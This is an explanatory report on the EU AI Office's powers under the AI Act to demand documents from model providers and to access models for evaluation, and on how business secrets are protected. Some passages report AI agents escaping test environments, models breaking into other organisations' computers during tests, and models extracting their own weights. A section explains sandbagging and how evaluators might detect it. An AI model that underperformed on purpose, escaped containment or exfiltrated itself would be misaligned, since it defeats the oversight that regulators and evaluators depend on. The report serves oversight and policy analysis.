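# The EU AI Office's access to general-purpose AI models and its duty to protect business secrets

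## Who supervises AI models in the EU and what developers keep secret

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that develop large AI models to document how they built and tested them. Companies that develop the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose to the public. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks whether companies comply.

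The Commission cannot easily check a developer's claims from the outside. Suppose a company reports that its model gives no real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and that nobody could steal the model from its servers. The Commission can learn something by using the public product, but to verify either claim properly it needs the company's test results and details of its security arrangements, and perhaps the model itself. The company has good reason to keep all of these secret, because competitors would like to have them and some would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a hostile state. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the legal power to demand documents and examine models, and the same law requires it to keep what it sees confidential.

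### The models and companies within the rules

A chatbot is a product built on an AI model, the trained core that writes its answers. Article 3 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in its current wording, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Because this definition is imprecise, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. This is only an indication. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech does not qualify. The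 guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Providers based outside the EU are also covered and must appoint a representative inside it. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the EU in the course of business, and the Act does not cover research and testing before that point. The model can be supplied as a download, through a chatbot on a website, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs while the model stays on the provider's computers. A download reveals much more than an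 API does, because it gives the customer the model itself and not only its outputs.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have heavier duties. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this smaller group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that come with such capabilities. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over an AI, and offensive hacking.

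Deciding which models are "the most advanced" takes judgment, so the legislators set a numerical threshold. Under Article 51(2), as quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model is presumed to have capabilities at that level once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. The total includes later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

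The computing threshold is a stand-in for capability. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark scores for instance. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the danger, because it treats safeguards as part of complying with those duties.

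The threshold also stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it, while the standard for "most advanced" keeps rising. As training runs grow, the threshold will cover models well behind the leading ones, and their providers should have a decent case for exemption. Even notifying the Commission requires a provider to give up some secrecy, because it must state the model's training compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated that figure.

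### The AI Office and the Commission

The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission set it up by a decision of January 2024, and it is part of the Commission rather than a separate legal entity. It employs more than 125 people across all its tasks, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*.

The Act uses both names. Providers supply their documentation and report serious incidents to "the AI Office", while "the Commission" designates models as carrying systemic risk and imposes fines. The wording roughly follows the division of work between the staff who handle a file and the institution that takes binding decisions. The difference has no legal effect, because under Article 3(47) every reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, whereas national authorities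 supervise many other AI products.

A company that shares secrets with the AI Office is sharing them with the Commission. The AI Office also has units that promote European AI research and industry, so an American or Chinese developer might reasonably want to know which officials may read its documents.

### What providers must document

Articles 53 and 55 contain most of the written duties. Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, reproduces the part of the annex that applies only to models with systemic risk.

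| What the provider must produce | Which models | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results | All general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build products on the model | All general-purpose models | Those companies |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose models | No recipient named in Article 53 |
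| A summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | The public |
| Detailed account of evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, adversarial testing, fine-tuning and system architecture | Models with systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Reports of serious incidents | Models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |

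Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks they find, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. A provider that publishes its model, including the weights, under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce the technical documentation or the information for product builders, unless the model carries systemic risk.

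Article 53 treats trade secrets differently depending on who receives the information. Companies that build on a model are entitled, under Annex XII of the Act, to information such as its architecture, its number of parameters and the type and provenance of its training data, but this entitlement is subject to the protection of trade secrets. The documentation that goes to the AI Office is not subject to this limit. Instead, Articles 53 and 55 place it, including any trade secrets, under the confidentiality rules of Article 78. A provider's protection therefore depends on how well those rules work.

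The provider writes all of this documentation about its own model. A reader can find gaps and contradictions in it but cannot rerun a test from a description. The documentation does not include the model's weights or source code, which the Commission can access only through its separate power to evaluate models.

### The Code of Practice

Some of these duties are general. For example, a provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", but Article 55 does not define "adequate". Independent experts therefore wrote a code of concrete practices, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk.

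Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission's web page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls it the most prominent large developer not to have signed.

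A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission focuses on checking that it does. Providers that have not signed must show compliance in other ways, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. A company that does not sign because it wants to keep information private could therefore have to disclose more.

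Signatories to the safety and security chapter send the AI Office a framework describing how they manage systemic risk, and a report on each model concerned. They send these documents through EU SEND, a transfer platform that keeps them confidential and unaltered, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### What developers keep secret, and why

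Article 3 does not define source code or weights, two of the most sensitive items. Source code here means the instructions that programmers write to prepare data, train the model and run it for customers. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it and has suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it.

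Developers also guard their training data and their training methods (the order of the stages, the settings, and what they tried and abandoned). A rival with this information could skip much of the expensive experimentation. Safety test results are sensitive because a thorough report records which requests got past the safeguards, so it can serve as instructions for misuse. It may also embarrass the company.

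EU law has a test for which of these count as trade secrets. Under *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), information is a trade secret if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it, either as a body or "in the precise configuration and assembly of its components";
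- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that the EU definition of a trade secret follows Article 39.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, so a developer from outside Europe will find it familiar. "Business secret" is a looser term that covers trade secrets and other confidential business information.

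Weights kept behind an API on well-guarded servers easily pass this test, but published weights do not. Training data is a harder case because much of it comes from web pages that anyone can read. It probably still passes under the phrase about configuration and assembly, because the selection and mixture of the data are not public.

It is less clear whether safety test results qualify as trade secrets. In the directive's preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that information can have commercial value if disclosing it would harm the holder's business interests, strategic position or ability to compete. That is broad enough to cover a list of working attacks on a company's product. They add that protection should not extend to disclosures in the public interest that reveal wrongdoing. A bare finding that a model is dangerous seems less likely to qualify than the method that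 produced it.

A trade secret is also easier to lose than a patent, which survives publication. The directive creates no exclusive right to a secret, so a rival who discovers the same thing independently may use it. The holder can go to court for damages and injunctions if the secret is stolen. EUR-Lex's summary *EU rules on protecting trade secrets* states that obtaining a trade secret is lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it, so the holder has no such claim against a regulator. The directive leaves public authorities' own duties of confidentiality in place. A provider therefore cannot use it to refuse the Commission access, but can use it to insist on confidentiality.

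The directive is about commercial harm. If a competitor learns how a company mixed its training data, the company loses part of its lead to that competitor. The loss may be very large, but it falls mainly on the company, and a court can estimate it in money.

Theft of the weights of a highly capable model also harms the provider commercially, but the danger to the public is worse. The thief can run the model where the provider cannot monitor it or cut off access, and can train away the safeguards. Copies are easy to make, and no injunction will recover them all. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the people who suffer have no connection with the company. The law deals with this danger mainly through the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The European Commission also counts it as a reportable serious incident if somebody extracts a model's parameters, or if the model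 does so itself. These provisions concern the provider's own security, but every copy or connection that a provider opens for an inspector must also be defended. An official's promise of confidentiality addresses the commercial worry fairly well, but it gives no protection against a capable hacker.

### When the duties and powers began

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could neither compel nor fine them. It held technical compliance dialogues instead. According to a European Commission FAQ, the AI Office used these to receive information from providers and work with them on how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office still prefers to begin with such dialogues and may use its formal powers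 if they fail.

Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Whether later updates to those models also get the extra time depends on what counts as the same model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model. Under this interpretation, an update from 2026 could still qualify for the later deadline if it is based on an older training run, and outsiders will often be unable to tell whether it is.

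According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change the date when enforcement against model providers starts.

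## Requests for documents and information

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider of a general-purpose AI model to supply documents or other information in writing. This demand, called a request for information, is the Commission's mildest enforcement power. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page has five short paragraphs, which the July 2026 amendments did not change.

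### Dialogue before a request

Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider has no right to a dialogue, and Article 91 does not prescribe its form or length. A dialogue could help both sides, because the provider can explain what records it keeps and officials can then request only the relevant ones.

The AI Office still holds the informal technical compliance dialogues it relied on before August 2026. The European Commission's online FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes these as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and says officials expect to continue them and perhaps hold more. It is unclear whether they also count as the structured dialogue in Article 91, but this matters little because the structured dialogue is optional.

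A provider can decline to answer a question in an informal dialogue without breaching Article 91, but once the Commission sends a formal request, the provider must answer and risks a fine if the answer is wrong. Providers therefore have a reason to cooperate early, and some seem to have benefited from doing so. When the Commission sent its first requests in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider would receive one, because officials had already been in very close dialogue with some of them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

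### What the Commission may ask for

One of the two kinds of material that Article 91 covers is the documentation providers must write under Articles 53 and 55. Orrick (2024), a law firm, takes this to include technical documentation, capabilities and risk assessments. This category should also include a provider's written copyright policy. On the most natural reading, the Commission need not show why it needs these documents, because the Act already requires the provider to have them.

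The Commission may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" with the Act. This lets it request information that isn't in any existing document. For example, it could ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, and the provider would have to find out and answer in writing.

The main limit on this second kind of material is that it must be "necessary" for deciding whether the provider is meeting a duty in the Act. The question about employees easily meets this test, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against theft. A question about what the company plans to charge next year would probably fail, because no duty in the Act depends on the price. A harder case would be a request for every internal message about a safety test, when the test report and a few interim results would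 be enough to judge whether the company tested properly. The provider could reasonably reply that the rest is not necessary. The EU courts have developed this limit in competition cases, which matter most when a company refuses to answer.

The necessity requirement limits the Commission less than it may seem to, because Article 91 does not require it to suspect that the provider has broken the law. Checking compliance is a sufficient purpose, so officials can send similar questions to many companies at once. Article 91 also covers the provider's compliance with the whole Regulation, including the duty to notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold. A law-firm note on the legal news site Mondaq describes requests to model providers more narrowly, as a way to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

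Some providers may have a better objection based on timing. A provider that has only older models, and so has until August 2027 to comply, could argue that the Commission has nothing to assess yet. The Commission might answer that it needs to know which models are old enough to qualify for the later deadline, and a request for at least that information seems necessary.

### What a request contains and who answers it

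Every request must contain:

- its legal basis;
- its purpose;
- the information the Commission wants;
- the period within which the provider must supply it;
- the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The stated purpose of a request is especially useful to the provider, which can object to questions unrelated to that purpose. A vague purpose makes this harder.

Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum period for answering a request. In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed procedural rules in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, but these cover model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to a fine, not requests for information. The Commission therefore chooses each deadline itself, and a provider that finds it too short has to ask for more time. Under Recital 164 of the Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation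 and information*, providers have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (the checking of products already on sale), unless the Act gives them more specific ones.

The provider or its representative must supply the information. If the provider is a company, this duty falls to the people authorised by law or by the company's statutes to represent it, such as its directors. Authorised lawyers may send the answers instead, but the company remains fully responsible for them, including any that are misleading. Many of the largest developers are American or Chinese, and their authorised representatives in the EU may handle the exchange. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of an authorised representative as a person or company located in the EU that has accepted a written mandate to carry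 out the provider's obligations and procedures under the Act.

Under Article 91, the Commission gets only a company's official account, so the rules on who answers matter. The article does not allow officials to question an engineer in person or search an office. JD Supra's 2024 legal analysis *The EU AI Act* links interviews, statements and inspections to the Commission's separate market-surveillance powers, which concern AI systems, the products built on models. According to Mondaq, officials inspecting an AI system within the AI Office's exclusive remit may visit the provider's premises and interview people there.

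### Requests that start outside the AI Office

The scientific panel can also prompt a request. The Commission selects the panel's experts for their up-to-date knowledge of AI, and they advise the AI Office and, when asked, national authorities (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

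The panel must ask the Commission to send a provider a binding request for information, because it cannot send one itself. It must give proper reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to send the request. For these requests, the information must be "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks. Article 91 does not also require it to help assess one provider's compliance, so the panel's questions could be somewhat broader. For example, if the panel wanted to know whether a new training method makes models better at deceiving their evaluators, answers from several developers might help it advise the AI Office even if nobody suspected any of them of breaking a rule.

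Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national authority can also ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a model. It can do this when it lacks the information it needs to finish investigating a high-risk AI product built on that model, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Office must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Some of what a provider tells the AI Office may therefore reach a regulator in a member state, which must keep it confidential.

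Companies that build products on a model may complain to the AI Office about its provider, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a request for documents or information. The Commission has opened a channel for these complaints and a separate tool for whistleblowers.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but the law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU.

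Only the earlier date, 24 August, fits the other evidence. On 26 August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which began on Monday 24 August. According to AFP's report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission's public confirmation on 1 September followed a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen had published over the weekend of Saturday 29 August. The lawyers may have taken the later date from that post.

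Sources also disagree about how many companies received questions. Euractiv and Mondaq both report that more than 30 received questions about copyright, and that developers of advanced models received a separate set about safety. But the Commission's statement of 1 September gives more than 30 as the total. A Commission spokesman had already given the same total to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, adding that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, published by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports a breakdown that Virkkunen gave in October: about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the safety questions, and about 20 received the copyright questions. These rounded figures add up to about 30, so the Commission's total almost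 certainly covers both groups. The groups may overlap a little, since Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

At first the Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. She also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

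The Commission's requests followed a summer in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It asked about cybersecurity and the physical protection of the infrastructure. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

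The questions about outside evaluators show how the necessity test might work in practice. Virkkunen later told journalists that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use external experts to test them. Article 55 requires evaluation of the model, including adversarial testing, but does not state that outsiders must do it. Signatories to the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter do commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions. The Commission can probably still put the question to a company that has not signed, because the use of independent testers is good evidence of whether an evaluation was adequate. A developer might have more reason to object to the guidance that accompanied the requests, which Virkkunen said covered how such an external evaluation should work. The Commission can use a request for information to ask what a company did, but Article 91 gives it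 no power to tell the company what to do next.

The Commission sent copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It asked them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and to supply the missing summaries. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had already reported that several major developers had been slow to meet the disclosure rules and had made only vague disclosures, although Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, had published detailed summaries.

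The copyright letters are consistent with the policy of trying informal methods first, at least for the companies that had ignored earlier questions. The safety letters are less consistent with it, because the Commission sent formal requests to about ten companies within its first month of enforcement, although it left out some developers it had already been talking to. Mätzler, who had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

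### Whether a company may ignore a "simple" request

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, including competition law, a company does not have to answer a "simple request", but it can be fined if it answers and misleads the Commission. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision and can then fine the company for not responding.

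Mondaq reports that the AI Act distinguishes between kinds of request for AI systems within the AI Office's exclusive remit. Under Article 75, these are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Article 91, which applies to models, has only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that requests for information would become mandatory in August 2026.

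A model provider must answer even a request with "simple" in its title if the Commission sent it under Article 91. It is less clear why the AI Office used the word. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. This resembles the two-stage procedure in competition law, and the AI Office may have adopted it as a matter of practice. The wording of Article 91 can be confusing, because a request has to mention the fines for bad answers but not those for failing to answer. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request. But a company fined after one "simple" request could argue that the title had misled it, which is a good reason for the Commission to send a second request before imposing a fine.

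### The replies

By early November the companies had answered the initial safety questions, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. Virkkunen told reporters this in Lisbon, according to the Portuguese news report *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, published by ECO. She was speaking about the requests to the largest companies, so her remarks do not show whether all recipients of the copyright questions had also replied. The contents of the replies are not public.

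The AI Office had sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, this time about specific incidents in which AI agents had escaped from their test environments. Virkkunen said that requests for information are always the first step and that the Commission could open investigations later. The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe counted about 40 people working on AI safety among the office's 140 employees, and they must read the replies as well as the reports that providers already send.

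### What documents cannot show

A provider's documents record what the provider tested and what it chose to write down. The threat of a fine discourages the provider from lying about its results or hiding part of them, but the documents still can't include results from tests it never ran.

Suppose the Commission asks a developer whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer truthfully reports that it asked the model 500 dangerous questions and the model refused nearly all of them. Officials can criticise the choice of questions and ask whether anyone tried rewording the ones the model refused. If nobody did, the officials know that the evidence is weak, but not how dangerous the model is. Similarly, a company can describe every lock and password rule it has, but a skilled intruder might still find a way in that the company had not thought of.

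Developers may also lack information about past events. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Providers had sent incident reports, but she said these did not give the Commission an overall picture. More requests can help where the company has relevant records it has not examined, such as logs of what an agent did on the internet, but they help much less if the company did not keep the logs.

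Whistleblowers and customers can fill some of these gaps. An employee might reveal that the company abandoned a worrying test, and the Commission could then ask for the partial results. But a whistleblower can only report what somebody at the company saw. Officials or their experts have to question the model themselves to find out how it responds to a question the developer never asked.

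## Access to a model for evaluation

The AI Office can test a model as well as ask its provider about it. Article 92 of the AI Act calls such a test an evaluation and allows the Commission to require access to the model for it. The article, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, mentions APIs and source code, and otherwise refers only to "further appropriate technical means and tools". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

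### The two grounds for an evaluation

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and it does not have to request information first.

Information can be insufficient because the provider left something out or because it never ran the relevant test. Article 92 does not require the provider to be at fault, so both cases should count as insufficient. A provider would have a better objection if the Commission demanded access without first asking an obvious follow-up question.

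CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, wanted the Implementing Regulation to state that the Commission may demand access to a model only as a last resort. The Act already requires something close to this for compliance checks. For systemic risks, the proposal would add a condition that Article 92 does not contain, and the Commission did not adopt it. If a model might already be helping criminals attack hospitals, it would be hard to justify several weeks of correspondence before anyone could test it. CCIA Europe has a stronger argument when it cites Article 78(2), under which authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work. That limit applies whether the AI Office is checking compliance or investigating systemic risks.

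### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Article 90, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Article 51 conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground would be useful if a model trained with fairly little computing power turned out to be unusually capable, because the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk and then evaluate it on that basis.

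The panel must describe the relevant facts, give its reasons and name a contact point at the provider, but it does not have to prove its suspicion. It can include information it gathered on its own initiative. For example, members might notice that the public version of a model solves hacking exercises that the provider had reported as too hard for the model.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use any of its powers over model providers, and it might well begin with a request for information. The AI Office can also investigate systemic risks without an alert, because an alert is only one of the reasons for investigating under Article 92.

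The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. Their terms last two years, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). So far the panel has contributed to the Commission's written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026). The Commission asked whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Its report does not mention any qualified alert, and the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations.

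### From consultation to an access decision

The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting access, to learn about the provider's internal tests, its safeguards against systemic risks and its other precautions.

BSA, a lobby group for business software companies whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Commission to make this dialogue compulsory (BSA, 2026). It argued that the provider's existing documents might resolve the AI Office's concerns and make more intrusive access unnecessary. The final text leaves the dialogue optional. Officials will usually want one anyway, because only the provider knows which internal versions and testing tools exist. But a compulsory dialogue would always warn the provider in advance, and a reluctant provider could use it to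 delay the evaluation.

The Commission then adopts an access decision. Like a request for information, the decision must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. It must also give reasons and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Under the Implementing Regulation, it must also specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, so the company's engineers should be able to tell from it what to set up.

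The Implementing Regulation sets no standard deadline. A provider can request an extension before its deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether the provider has given good reasons and whether an extension would harm the investigation. The provider must still give access "without undue delay", so it should not wait for the deadline if it can be ready sooner.

All of this can happen before the Commission opens formal proceedings that might end in a fine. An evaluation therefore doesn't mean that the provider is accused of breaking the rules, especially when it investigates a systemic risk. Once the provider gives access, the AI Office or its appointed experts can begin testing.

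### What the Commission may demand

Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation contains a list of what access "may include":

- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which it does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify "the system state" while interacting with the model;
- all levels of access that the provider gives its own employees.

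The Commission can ask for less than this, and probably for things that are not on the list. It published a draft implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land, quotes much of the draft's wording on access, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises it.

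| Subject | AI Act, Article 92 | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of access | APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code" | Also internal access, weights, hosting infrastructure and system state | The same list as the draft |
| Employees' access | Not mentioned | "all levels of access granted to employees" | All these levels, and possibly more |
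| Link to the purpose | The request must state its purpose and reasons | No necessity test, according to BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's activity | Not mentioned | The Commission may order the provider to "disable and remove" logging | The Commission may order the provider to "disable" logging |
| Speed | Within the period set in the request | In a timely and effective manner, according to Digital Watch | "without undue delay" and within the time limit |

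BSA had asked the Commission to delete source code, weights, employee-level access and the power to modify the system state from the list. The Commission kept them all and broadened the wording on employees, so that access may now include "but is not limited to" what employees have. The Future of Life Institute had supported the list. Uuk (2026) argued in the institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a detailed list would reduce the risk of long legal battles over what the Act's short phrase covers.

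The industry groups got a sentence tying access to the purpose of the evaluation, but it is weaker than they wanted. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The sentence instead uses "appropriate", which is looser than "necessary". An API and a full set of weights might both be appropriate for answering the same question, but if the API is enough, the weights are not necessary. A provider could still rely on the strict limit in Article 78 and on another paragraph of Article 2, which refers to the elements of the model that are "necessary" for the evaluation. If a developer refuses access, the courts would decide whether the list as a whole goes further than the Act allows.

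### Looking for a hidden cyber capability

Some forms of access reveal much more than others. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is poor at breaking into computers, but the AI Office suspects that it is much better. The developer's tests may have been too short, or may have counted refusals as failures. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

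The AI Office has set up a consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and the French national testing laboratory LNE, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Capgemini will develop tools for evaluating offensive cyber capabilities and carry out technical assessments on demand.

An evaluator with API access can send the model hacking exercises and read its responses. If the model breaks into a test server, the evaluator knows that it can. A failure is much less informative because the model may be unable to do the exercise, may be refusing, or may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The provider may also filter out requests about hacking before they reach the model, in which case the evaluator learns little about the model itself.

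CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method for safety evaluations when documents are not enough. API access is the right method for some questions, such as whether an ordinary customer can get help with hacking, because the AI Office should then test what that customer gets, including the filters. But it is a poor way to show that a model lacks a capability.

Casper and colleagues made this argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), before the Commission had any of these powers. They argued that auditors with only black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, miss a good deal. With access to a model's internal workings, auditors can carry out stronger attacks, study more closely how the model arrives at an answer, and train it further to see what it can do.

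More recent evidence suggests that outside evaluators still rarely get this. Uuk cites work published in January 2026 by Charnock and colleagues, who found that evaluators outside the company usually have only API-level access and cannot examine a model's weights or internal calculations. He also cites METR, an organisation that tests advanced models. When METR examined OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

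Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. This is a little too strong, because an evaluator with only an API might become suspicious if a model failed easy exercises but solved harder ones of the same type. But his main point holds, because a model that underperformed consistently would not show this pattern.

**Internal access** most naturally means access to versions and tools that the company uses itself and does not sell. Two of these would help the evaluator in this case. The first is a version of the model without filters or refusal training. If that version solves the exercises, the model already had the capability and the safeguards were hiding it. The second is the full text of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which providers often show customers only in part. A note in that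 text about failing on purpose would be strong evidence of sandbagging. The absence of such a note would be weaker evidence of honesty, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that it can demand access to the model both with and without the developer's safeguards. He pointed out that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already distinguishes between testing a model's capabilities and testing the risk that remains with the safeguards on. Tests with safeguards show what the public faces today, but tests without them are needed to show what a thief who stole the weights or a customer who got around the filters could do.

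The final text does not contain the sentence Uuk wanted. The Commission can probably demand a version without safeguards anyway, at least where one exists, because employees who test the model are likely to use that version. It is less clear whether a provider that has no such version would have to make one.

**Source code.** BSA argued that access to source code adds nothing of value and could expose proprietary information to competitors. But the Act itself lets the Commission request source code, so deleting the mention of it from the Implementing Regulation would not have removed that power.

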